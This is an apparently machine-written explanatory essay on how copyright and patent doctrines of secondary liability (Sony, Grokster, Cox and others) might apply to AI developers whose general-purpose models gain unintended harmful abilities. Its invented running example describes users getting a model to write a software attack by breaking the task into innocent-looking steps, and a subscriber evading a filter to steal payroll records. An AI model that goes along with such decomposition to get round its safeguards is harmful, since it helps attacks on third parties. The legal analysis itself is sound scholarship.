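# Design-purpose liability tests and general-purpose AI models whose harmful capabilities were not intended

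## What is a design-purpose test, and why does it matter for AI models?

A design-purpose test is a legal rule that makes a toolmaker's liability for other people's misuse depend on what the maker built, adapted or promoted the tool to do. The maker of a crowbar is not normally liable to a burglary victim, because people buy crowbars for ordinary work. A seller who advertises the same crowbar for breaking into houses is more likely to be liable. The term covers rules that developed separately in copyright law, patent law and statutes against particular kinds of device. All of them assume that a tool has a purpose and that a court can identify it.

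General-purpose AI models do not fit that assumption well. One model can draft a letter, translate it, write software and sometimes write code that attacks other software, and its developer may have intended only some of these abilities. Can rules that depend on purpose hold a developer liable when someone causes harm with an ability the developer did not intend? If not, which other rules can?

### Liability for what someone else does

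Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong, while secondary liability is liability for a wrong that another person commits. Secondary liability therefore requires a direct wrongdoer, but victims sue someone other than that person for practical reasons. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), music companies had sued an internet provider because suing downloaders one at a time did little to reduce piracy.

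Copyright law has two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory liability is based on the defendant's own contribution to the infringement, such as encouraging it. A defendant is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives an example of each. Courts have held the owner of an entertainment venue vicariously liable for infringing performances there, whether or not the owner knew about the particular songs. Lower courts have held an agency contributorily liable for knowingly advertising infringing works, though that example predates *Cox*, which narrowed contributory liability. Design-purpose tests belong mainly to contributory liability.

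### Three families of test

A maker induces a wrong by taking specific steps to encourage it. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* (2005), for example, advertised their software for unlawful use.

Primary-purpose rules usually come from statutes that ban or penalise tools designed or adapted mainly for a forbidden end, or tools with little other use. A law against gadgets for opening other people's cars would be an example.

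The third family, substantial non-infringing use, depends on what the product can do. If the product has a real lawful use, a court cannot infer unlawful intent from the sale alone. That rule protected the maker of the Betamax video recorder in *Sony* (1984), because viewers could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

In *Cox*, Justice Clarence Thomas combined inducement and substantial non-infringing use into a single requirement of intent. A provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it has no substantial non-infringing use. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what their users do.

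These copyright rules do not govern a break-in to a computer network. They matter outside copyright because they are a well-developed version of an idea found in other areas of law. Thomas noted that patent law has matching provisions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, pointed out that the *Sony* Court had described secondary liability as a feature of virtually all areas of law.

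### The ladder of mental states

Much of the disagreement about toolmakers is about how guilty a state of mind the law should require. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, lists four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan ranked them in that order, from most to least blameworthy. Two more standards extend the ranking: wilful blindness, just below knowledge, and strict or absolute liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, at the bottom. The examples of purpose, knowledge and recklessness below come from the opinions in *Borden*.

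| Mental state | What it takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to bring about the result | A driver steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result, wanted or not | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian ahead and drives on, though he would prefer a clear road |
| Wilful blindness | The person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | A courier suspects that the case in his boot holds drugs and has a friend keep the key so that he never finds out |
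| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver does 80 miles an hour through a neighbourhood and hits a child |
| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk and did not | A driver reverses without looking, and it never occurs to her that someone might be behind the car |
| None | The law requires no guilty state of mind | A driver gets a parking ticket although she honestly believed the meter had time left |

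The Code defines negligence for criminal cases and requires a gross departure from reasonable care. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, a lesser lapse is enough, and much depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker would have expected it.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a more culpable mental state always satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one, so someone who acts on purpose also meets a requirement of recklessness. A rule that requires purpose, however, excludes people who acted only knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The Code also treats "designed" as equivalent to "purposely" when the word describes how a person acted. Drafters also apply "designed" to objects, as in "a tool designed for picking locks", and then it is less clear whether the maker's aim or the tool's features should decide the case.

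Wilful blindness, which is easy to confuse with carelessness, requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to do something to avoid learning it. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had bought a French rival's deep fryer in a foreign market, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The Court found enough evidence that Pentalpha had blinded itself to the patent, and treated that as equivalent to knowledge. However, Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, rejected the appeals court's looser standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk.

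The top two rungs can also overlap. In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor cited the tort-law principle that a person who acts while substantially certain of a result counts as having wanted it. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The U.S. Supreme Court majority ruled this out for copyright, reasoning that knowing some customers will infringe does not amount to intending that they do.

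### How developers make a general-purpose model

Under the EU AI Act definition that *Recital 97* accompanies, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is based entirely on what the model can do, although the Act does use purpose for finished products. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines putting an AI system into service as supplying it for first use "for its intended purpose".

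The model is a network of simple processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect data from across the internet and filter it, sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm changes the weights to correct the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad abilities.

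Developers then shape the base model through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, reward answers people prefer, or reward correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They alternate training with testing until the model meets their specifications.

Training does reflect the developer's purpose, since a developer who rewards working code wants a model that writes it. But developers don't add each ability by hand, as an engineer adds a record button to a video recorder, and people can use a skill the developer wanted for purposes the developer didn't intend. For example, systems that write functional code also help people create malware. New capabilities also sometimes emerge unpredictably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

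Developers try to limit misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts or restricting access. How well these safeguards work depends a good deal on how the model is released. A hosted model stays on servers that the company controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The company can watch for abuse, change the filters and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which makes the safeguards easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

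### Who stands between the developer and the user

Several firms may handle a model before anyone misuses it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, traced an eight-stage supply chain for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), from the creative works in the training data to the adjustments developers make before and after launch. One company may pre-train the model, a second may fine-tune it for a particular field, and a third may build it into a product with its own interface and filters. A business, often called the "deployer" in EU law, may then offer that product to its customers or staff. The user comes last and types the request.

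Each of these parties can have its own purpose. If a small firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on break-in techniques and sells it as a hacking aid, a court should have little trouble identifying the firm's purpose. That would not by itself show that the company that trained the original model shared that purpose. Lee and colleagues observe that a developer's secondary liability can also depend on the prompts that users supply.

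### The running example

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, advertises it for chat and coding, and sells access to it as a hosted service for a flat monthly fee. Nobody at the company chose training data to teach the model to attack computers or rewarded it for doing so. The terms of service forbid such attacks, and the company trained the model to refuse obvious requests for them.

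Some months after launch, outside researchers show that users can get the model to find a flaw in widely used software and write a working attack on it by breaking the job into innocent-looking steps. The company confirms the finding, adds a filter that stops most such requests, and keeps selling the model. A subscriber gets around the filter, uses the model to break into a small firm's payroll records, and disappears. The firm sues the company.

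The facts are invented but plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the AI developer Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview model on security-related tasks, and that the model's security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

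The subscriber is the direct wrongdoer, and the firm would have difficulty proving the company's state of mind. Nothing suggests that the company acted with purpose. Before the researchers found the ability, the company was at most negligent, and only if a reasonable developer would have tested for it. If its engineers had suspected the ability and launched the model anyway, the company might have been reckless. Several real developers were in a similar position in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Wilful blindness is harder to establish. Under the *Global-Tech* test, the engineers must have believed that the ability was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and simply not running a test may not count as such a step.

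After the finding, the company knows what the model can do. It may be practically certain that some subscriber will misuse it, without knowing who the subscriber or the victim will be. In later variations on the example, the company learns of the ability before launch, or it releases the weights for download and so has no account to close.

Under a strict design-purpose test, the researchers' finding changes very little. The company's aims and advertising remain the same, and so do the model's lawful uses. Only the company's knowledge has changed, and the *Cox* majority held that knowledge alone is not enough for liability.

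## Does having lawful uses protect the maker of a product that others misuse?

In US patent and copyright law, having lawful uses usually protects the maker if the case against the maker rests only on selling the product and knowing that some buyers will misuse it. A maker who also encourages the misuse loses this protection, as happened in *Grokster*. Judges disagree about how much lawful use a product needs and about whether to judge the whole product or only the part that does the harm.

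### The rule comes from patent law

Many patents cover a combination of parts. A competitor can sell one part, leave customers to add the rest, and argue that it never made the patented product. A federal court in Connecticut rejected that argument in *Wallace v. Holmes* (1871), holding the defendant liable for selling a burner intended for a patented lamp even though the burner alone had no patent. Congress added the doctrine judges had developed to the Patent Act in 1952.

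The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* (35 U.S.C. 271(c)), applies to anyone who sells or imports a material part of a patented invention, or equipment for carrying out a patented process. The seller or importer must know that the item is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing the patent, and the item must not be a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". A staple article is an ordinary product that people buy for many purposes, such as a typewriter or a camera.

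The phrase "especially made" concerns how and why someone produced the item, while the staple-article exception depends on what buyers can do with it. The two are compatible because judges use the product's uses as evidence of the seller's intent. If a part is useful only for infringement, the seller can hardly have had another use in mind.

The exception also keeps patent owners from controlling products their patents don't cover. If sellers of an item can be held liable, the patent owner effectively controls that item, even for customers who don't use the invention. For example, the owner of a lamp patent could end up deciding who sells glass. The Supreme Court warned in *Henry v. A.B. Dick* (1912) that holding sellers liable for goods with other lawful uses "would block the wheels of commerce".

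### The Betamax case

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder, which could record a programme while its owner was out or watching another channel. The studios wanted damages, a share of Sony's profits, and a court order that would either stop sales or make Sony alter the machine so that it could not record copyrighted broadcasts. They asked for nothing from viewers, including the one Betamax owner they named as a defendant, who was a client of their own law firm.

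In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), both sides surveyed several hundred owners of video recorders. Justice John Paul Stevens recounted that most owners used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once and erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their recorders this way at least half the time. A substantial number of owners also built up libraries of tapes.

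The trial judge ruled for Sony on two grounds. He held that recording free broadcasts at home was fair use, an exception in copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He also held that Sony would not be liable even if home recording did infringe, because it had sold a staple article. He assumed that Sony had constructive knowledge, meaning it should have known that people would probably record copyrighted programmes, but he thought commerce would suffer if that were enough for liability. Sony's instruction booklet had warned owners that unauthorised recording might break the law.

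The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. It thought a video recorder was unlike a photocopier, because companies sold recorders "for the primary purpose of reproducing television programming" and nearly all such programming was under copyright. On that view, the Betamax had no substantial lawful use. Stevens reported that the appeals court also treated Sony as knowing about the infringement, because copying protected programmes was either "the most conspicuous use" or "the major use" of the machine. The appeals court suggested that the trial court might order Sony to pay a continuing royalty instead of banning sales.

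A major-use test makes the maker's liability depend on what most customers do with the product. The Supreme Court rejected this test by five votes to four.

Stevens first dealt with the studios' best precedent, *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which a company had filmed *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film for public showing. He distinguished the case because that company had supplied the infringing work itself and advertised the showings, whereas Sony supplied a machine and had no contact with buyers after the sale. Sony had only constructive knowledge that some buyers would copy unlawfully, and Stevens found no copyright precedent for liability on that basis. He therefore borrowed from patent law. He wrote that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use it for legitimate purposes, then relaxed that condition: "Indeed, it need merely be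 capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

Time-shifting met this standard for two reasons. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, religious broadcasters and the producers of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, were happy for viewers to record their programmes. Where the owners objected, Stevens held that time-shifting at home was still fair use, because it was noncommercial and the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

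Stevens required only that the Betamax be capable of substantial lawful use, largely because a stricter rule would have harmed people outside the dispute. The two studios that sued owned well under 10% of television programming, but a ruling against the Betamax would also have affected others, including viewers who recorded football with the league's permission and broadcasters who gained an audience from such recording. He concluded that a copyright owner could not win against an equipment seller unless the remedy affected only that owner's programmes or the owner spoke for virtually all other copyright owners with a stake in the outcome. He also relied on evidence that authorised recording might grow, which a court would have to ignore if it counted only current uses.

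Stevens, however, declined to say how much lawful use was enough, because the Betamax's main use was lawful and that was enough on any view. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, would have allowed liability where virtually all of a product's use was infringing, and counted it in favor of liability if nobody would buy the product for its lawful uses alone. The majority did not need to say whether it agreed.

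### How much lawful use is enough?

File-sharing software raised that question twenty years later. Grokster and a similar company, StreamCast, distributed free programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most of the files were copyrighted music and films. The Supreme Court decided *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) on inducement, without deciding whether the programs had enough lawful use to protect the companies. Two groups of three justices addressed that issue in separate concurring opinions and reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence.

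In 2005, Justice Stephen Breyer thought Grokster's software passed the *Sony* test. An expert for the film and music companies had found that 75% of the files available through Grokster were infringing and another 15% probably were, which left about 10%. Breyer considered this share substantial because the Court had accepted a similar one for the Betamax in 1984, where about 9% of recordings were of sports, religious and educational programmes whose owners did not object. He accepted that 10% might be too little if the share would never rise, but he expected lawful file-sharing to grow as people exchanged public-domain films, free software and their own recordings. On his reading of *Sony*, a maker who does not encourage infringement is protected unless people will use the product "almost exclusively" to infringe.

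Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not accept the 10% figure. The same expert had testified that there was too little information to determine what those remaining files were, let alone whether they infringed. The other evidence of lawful use came mostly from written statements that the companies had collected, and some of it proved unreliable under questioning. The film archivist Richard Prelinger had declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through Grokster, but then testified that he had "no understanding of Grokster". Ginsburg also pointed out that the companies suing Grokster said they controlled 70% or 75% of the material on the networks, so the interests of other copyright owners carried much less weight than they had in *Sony*. Even a large number of lawful copies would not settle the matter for her, because it might be a tiny share of the total. She found no "near-exclusivity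 test" in *Sony* and would have sent the question back for a fuller record.

Breyer's comparison is weaker than the two similar percentages make it look. The 9% figure measured recordings that people made, while the 10% figure measured files on offer, which users may or may not have downloaded. The 9% also left out all the unauthorised time-shifting that the *Sony* Court held to be fair use, so the lawful share of Betamax recording was far higher. Breyer answered that the *Sony* Court had treated the authorised recordings as sufficient by themselves. That is a fair reading of parts of the *Sony* opinion, and Stevens, who wrote that opinion, joined Breyer. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had dissented in *Sony*, joined Ginsburg.

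In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court used Ginsburg's wording to define a service tailored to infringement, but it set no minimum percentage of lawful use. It didn't need to, because people clearly use internet connections lawfully.

### Should it matter whether the maker could have prevented the misuse?

Judge Richard Posner had taken a different approach two years before *Grokster*, in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003). Aimster let users of instant-messaging services search for and copy files on one another's computers. It encrypted every exchange, so its owner, John Deep, could say he did not know what people were copying. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples. For $4.95 a month, members of "Club Aimster" could download the 40 most popular songs with a single click.

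Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, thought both sides had misread *Sony*. The record companies wanted liability for any service whose provider knew of infringement, which would have endangered AOL's ordinary messaging system. Aimster wanted immunity for any service that someone could conceivably use lawfully. Posner reasoned that a shop owner who sells slinky dresses does not aid prostitution, even if he knows that some customers are prostitutes, but the owner of a massage parlour does if he knows that his staff sell only sex, even though they could give massages.

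Posner concluded that a court needs some estimate of how large the lawful and unlawful uses are. He listed five ways in which people might use Aimster lawfully, such as sharing songs by new bands that wanted the exposure, or downloading a copy of a CD they already owned but had left at home. The issue was how probable these uses were, and Aimster had produced no evidence that even one customer had used the service in any of these ways. The encryption did not help Deep either, because Posner treated it as wilful blindness, though he said that offering encryption does not by itself make a company liable.

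Posner then added a second requirement. If a file-sharing service has substantial infringing uses, the provider must show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been "disproportionately costly", even if the service also has lawful uses. This shifts the focus from what the product can do to what safeguards the provider could have added. It resembles a negligence test, in which a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

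That second requirement probably no longer works as a copyright rule. The *Grokster* majority wrote in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not find a company liable for contributory infringement merely because it failed to take steps to prevent infringement, if its product had substantial lawful uses. The *Cox* majority relied on the same footnote. Posner's point about evidence is easier to reconcile with those decisions, since a court can insist on real lawful uses without asking what safeguards would cost. Breyer read "capable" as requiring a plausible prospect of lawful use.

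### The whole product or one part of it?

A company can add lawful uses to almost any product by adding components. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, had to decide whether doing so protects the company from liability. Quanta sold computer drives that could both read and write optical discs. Ricoh held patents on methods of writing to discs, and offered evidence that the drives contained separate components that only carried out those methods. The trial court dismissed the claim because customers could also use the drives to read discs, which did not infringe the patents.

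The Federal Circuit disagreed. If Quanta had sold a bare microcontroller useful only for the patented methods, it would clearly have been liable. The court saw no reason for a different result if Quanta put that chip inside a larger product with a separable feature. Otherwise a company could escape liability by assembling the product before selling it, and a company that made both the component and the finished product could never be liable under section 271(c).

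Ricoh's illustration was a patented way of taking messages on an answering machine. Suppose a manufacturer sells one machine by itself and another with a built-in telephone, and customers infringe the patent in the same way with both. If judges looked only at the whole product, the manufacturer would be liable for the plain machine but not for the one with the telephone, because people can also use that one to make calls.

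Judge Arthur Gajarsa dissented. *Integrating infringing component into larger product does not escape contributory infringement* (2009), a post on the patent-law blog Filewrapper, summarised his three objections. He thought the statute required the components to be sold or offered separately, and Quanta had sold them only as part of its drives. He also thought the majority's reading was broader than the Supreme Court's guidance allowed. His third objection was that the majority was really objecting to how Quanta designed and manufactured its components, while the statute concerns selling them. The statute's text, which refers to a person who sells "a component", gives him some support. But the majority had the better argument about evasion, and the Federal Circuit soon applied its approach to software.

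In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the patent covered a method of filling in forms on a screen without typing. Microsoft's Outlook included a pop-up calendar for picking dates. Outlook as a whole had lawful uses, such as sending email, but the court considered the calendar tool separately and upheld the jury's finding of infringement. *i4i v. Microsoft* (2010) concerned Microsoft Word's editor for custom XML, which labels the contents of a document so that other programs can read them. The court again considered the editor separately from the rest of the program. Microsoft pointed to lawful uses of the editor itself, including saving documents in an older format. The jury could still find these uses insubstantial, because they deprived users of the benefit that made custom XML worth using. A lawful use therefore had to be a practical use of the disputed feature itself.

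These decisions are compatible with *Sony*. The Betamax used the same mechanism to record a football match and a Disney film, so a court could not separate a lawful part from an infringing one. Quanta could have sold drives that only read discs, and Microsoft could have removed the calendar tool and left Outlook working. The Federal Circuit's approach requires a part that engineers can identify and remove.

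It is unsettled whether a feature can be judged separately from the whole product in copyright law. The *Ricoh* majority thought the principles were generally the same in patent and copyright law, and Thomas drew the same parallel in *Cox*. A copyright owner could therefore argue that one feature of a service is tailored to infringement even if the service as a whole is not. *Cox* did not raise the issue because the claim concerned ordinary internet access.

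### The case for the rule and the case against it

Breyer gave the fullest defence of a rule protecting products that have lawful uses. He argued that inventors can know before launch whether the rule protects them, without guessing how a judge will later weigh good uses against bad ones. Under the law at the time, a court could award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, so an inventor held liable for customers' copying of 10,000 songs would owe at least $7.5 million. Breyer feared that people working in garages and dorm rooms would abandon useful products rather than risk a trial over business plans and market forecasts.

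He also argued that nobody can reliably predict how people will use a new product. The first Betamax tapes lasted an hour, too short for a feature film. Yet Posner noted that people later used video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented, which gave the film industry an enormous new market. If the studios had won in 1984, they might have lost this market, which they had not yet recognized.

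The most serious criticism of the rule is that it protects the maker of a product with enough lawful uses regardless of how much harm the product does or how cheaply the maker could reduce it. Sony could have left out the fast-forward button, which made it easier to skip advertisements. It could also have let broadcasters send a signal that blocked recording, as the dissent suggested. Posner observed that the *Sony* majority did not discuss either possibility. A maker that knows of an inexpensive fix has no reason under this rule to adopt it, so victims suffer harm that the fix would have prevented.

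Breyer replied that judges are poorly placed to redesign products. In *Grokster*, the film studios and the companies that sold filters told the Court that filtering out infringing files would be easy. Grokster said it would be hard, and several apparently disinterested computer scientists agreed. Under *Sony*, a judge does not have to decide who is right. Breyer added that copyright owners had other remedies. They could sue the people who copied. After record companies began doing so in 2003, the number of Americans downloading files fell from about 35 million to 23 million in a year, according to one survey. Copyright owners could also encrypt their works or ask Congress to change the law.

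Both replies are weaker in some other settings, including the running example. There, the subscriber has disappeared, so the firm has nobody but the company to sue. The company has already built a filter, so a court would have evidence of what at least one safeguard cost and how well it worked. The company also keeps control of its hosted model, whereas Sony had no control over a Betamax once it was sold. If a court applied Posner's cost test to computer break-ins, the company would have to show that stronger protection was too expensive. Under the rule in *Cox*, it would not have to show this, because the model has lawful uses.

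## What must a maker do to be liable for encouraging misuse?

A maker is liable for inducement if it takes active steps to encourage an unlawful use and people then use the product that way. Once this is proved, the product's lawful uses no longer protect the maker. Knowing about the misuse does not count as encouraging it, and since *Cox*, neither does continuing to serve customers despite that knowledge. Most inducement cases therefore depend on whether a company's words and acts show that it wanted its customers to break the law.

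### From *Ben Hur* to the Patent Act

The modern rule goes back to *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the *Ben Hur* case that Stevens distinguished in *Sony*. Kalem hired a man to write a scenario from the novel, filmed actors performing the scenes, and sold the films to wholesalers. At the time, authors had the exclusive right to dramatise their books, and showing the film to an audience infringed that right. Kalem argued that it had only sold the films and had never shown them.

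Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared Kalem with the sellers in two Massachusetts cases about liquor. In one, the court held that a seller who was indifferent to the buyer's unlawful plans was not responsible merely because he knew or supposed they existed. In the other, the seller had sold the liquor with a view to illegal resale, and the court would not let him recover the price. Holmes accepted that it could be hard to say when a seller becomes an accomplice, but he did not find Kalem's case hard, because the company "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the unlawful use. It had promoted its film as the most superb moving-picture spectacle ever produced in America.

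Holmes also noted that public showing was the most conspicuous use for the films and the one for which Kalem had made them. *Kalem* therefore left some doubt about whether advertising would be enough for liability if the product had many other uses.

Before 1952, courts treated inducement of patent infringement as evidence of contributory infringement and not as a separate wrong, as Justice Samuel Alito explained in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Congress then gave inducement its own provision, section 271(b), which applies to anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent". The exception for staple articles appears only in the neighbouring provision on selling components, so it does not protect someone who induces infringement. Courts later found inducement where sales staff had demonstrated an infringing use, or where a company's promotional film and brochures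 had shown one.

### What the file-sharing companies did

The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because their programs had lawful uses. It read *Sony* as protecting the maker of any such product unless the maker knew of specific infringements while contributing to them and failed to act. The programs used no central server, so the companies could not see which files people were copying.

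The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. Justice David Souter wrote that under *Sony*, a court may not presume unlawful intent from a product's design or sale, but it need not ignore real evidence of intent. He adopted the inducement rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object through clear statements or other affirmative steps.

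The *Grokster* opinion describes unusually frank internal documents from StreamCast. Copyright owners had sued Napster, then the best-known file-sharing service, and StreamCast wanted its users. StreamCast gave away a program that worked with Napster's, and an executive wrote that if a court shut Napster down, the company would be ready to "capture the flood of their 32 million users". One draft advertisement said that Napster might start charging or have to close, then asked, "What will you do to get around it?" The chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued because that was the best way to get in the news.

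There was less evidence against Grokster. It put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it, and it sent users a newsletter promoting Grokster's access to popular copyrighted works.

Souter stressed three features of the evidence. First, both companies were courting former Napster users, who had shown that they wanted free copies of copyrighted music. Second, neither company had tried to build a filter or any other tool to reduce infringement. StreamCast had also turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its networks. Third, both companies earned their money by showing advertisements to people using the programs, so their revenue grew with use, and most of that use was infringing.

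Evidence that the defendants courted Napster users mattered most. Souter wrote that the revenue evidence alone would not justify inferring unlawful intent. That seems right, because almost any business that sells advertising earns more when people use its product more. In footnote 12, he similarly allowed a missing filter to strengthen other evidence of intent but not to replace it. He thought that holding a maker liable merely for failing to prevent infringement would come too close to undoing *Sony*, since any maker without a filter could then lose the protection that lawful uses give.

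The Supreme Court also excluded ordinary parts of selling a product, such as technical support and updates, as grounds for liability. But it counted Grokster's and StreamCast's replies to users who asked for help finding and playing copyrighted films and music as evidence against them. The difference seems to be that the infringement was obvious from the requests themselves, though Grokster's founder said he often had not read such e-mails fully before replying.

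An unlawful message can be evidence of a company's purpose even if no customer saw it. The record did not show whether StreamCast had released its draft advertisements, but Souter relied on them because they revealed what the company was trying to do. An inducer can also be liable for infringement by customers who did not respond to its advertising. Once a court finds that a company intended and encouraged infringement, distributing the product becomes part of the wrong. Liability still requires actual infringement, which was easy to show in *Grokster*, where people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. The Court found enough evidence for the claim to proceed and sent the case back to the lower courts without holding the companies liable.

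### Does an inducer have to know that the use is unlawful?

In patent law, an inducer must know that the acts it encourages are infringing. The statute is unclear on this point. Justice Alito compared it to saying that a used-car salesman induced a customer to buy a damaged car, which could mean that the salesman knew about the damage or only that the car turned out to be damaged. He resolved the ambiguity by looking at the provision on selling components, which a majority of the Court had read in 1964 to require knowledge of the patent. He saw no good reason for inducement to require less.

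Alito then held that wilful blindness satisfies this requirement. Pentalpha had copied a French deep fryer without telling its patent lawyer. There was no direct evidence that it knew of the patent before April 1998, when it heard that the French firm had sued one of its American customers. But Pentalpha had researched the market and thought the fryer valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. Alito could think of no reason to keep the copying from the lawyer except to be able to claim "plausible deniability" later.

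Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that a person can think a product probably infringes a patent, still conclude that it does not, and so not know of any infringement. He also thought the doctrine of wilful blindness was unnecessary, since jurors can infer actual knowledge from evasive behaviour. The facts of the case support his second point, because they might have persuaded a jury that Pentalpha knew of the infringement.

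A court can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the maker must still have encouraged the misuse. Pentalpha plainly knew that retailers were selling its fryers in the United States, and the only doubt was whether it knew about the patent. In the running example, if the AI company had strongly suspected that its model could attack computers and cancelled a test to avoid finding out, a court might treat the company as knowing about the ability. Under an inducement rule, the firm whose payroll records the subscriber stole would still have to show that the company encouraged break-ins.

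### A company that knew and kept serving

Grokster and StreamCast knew about infringement and encouraged it, whereas the defendant in *Cox* knew about it but had not encouraged it. Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor to detect people sharing their music and trace them to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices.

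Cox told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had a system of escalating penalties. It sent a warning after the second notice about an account, and after further notices it cut off access until the subscriber responded. If notices kept coming, the subscriber had to phone and listen to a warning before getting service back. After 13 notices, Cox could end the subscription. It did so only 32 times in the period covered by the lawsuit, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands of subscribers who had not paid their bills. The music companies also pointed to statements by employees who were frustrated with the notices and did not want to lose revenue by acting on them. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about.

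A jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the finding of vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe was enough. It also ordered a new calculation of damages.

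On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable, and Thomas wrote for a seven-justice majority. Under his test, the music companies had to show either inducement or a service tailored to infringement. He found no inducement because Cox had never promoted infringement and had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and terminations. He noted the dispute about how seriously Cox had enforced its policy but did not resolve it. His test did not require him to, since even weak enforcement does not encourage anyone to infringe.

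### What *Cox* closed off and what it left open

*Cox* ended claims that rest only on a provider's knowledge of infringement and its failure to stop it. Many lower courts had used a test from *Gershwin*, a 1971 appeals court decision, under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. *How the Supreme Court Unified Patent and Copyright Inducement Standards*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson, concluded that this test did not survive. Even repeated notices about a particular account are now insufficient without evidence that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

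Thomas presented this as settled law, citing *Kalem*, *Sony* and footnote 12 of *Grokster*, but these precedents support him less than he suggested. The passage he quoted from *Kalem* described a liquor seller indifferent to what a buyer might do, and Sony had no contact with its customers after a sale. Neither kept serving a particular customer after repeated notice of infringement. Thomas also quoted footnote 12 without its opening condition, which limits the footnote to cases with no other evidence of intent.

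That condition probably still matters, because the U.S. Supreme Court did not overrule *Grokster*. A copyright owner who has some evidence of encouragement can presumably still use a missing filter or a tolerant policy as further support. Vicarious liability is also unaffected, because the Court declined to review that part of the Fourth Circuit's decision.

What counts as tailoring is less clear. Thomas defined a tailored service as one without substantial lawful uses, but he also wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier". Sotomayor understood the majority to allow liability for an internet provider that designs its service to facilitate infringement. A copyright owner could therefore argue that a design choice proves intent even if the service has many lawful uses. Thomas's definition makes that argument difficult, though a design choice might still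 be evidence of inducement.

A plaintiff might also argue that *Cox* should not protect a company that can control how its product is used. Thomas observed that internet providers cannot tell one user of a connection from another and cannot directly control what people do with it. The company that runs a hosted AI model, by contrast, can record requests and block answers. But Thomas did not make his rule depend on a provider's lack of control, so a court would have to narrow *Cox* to accept the argument.

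### The objection to a closed list

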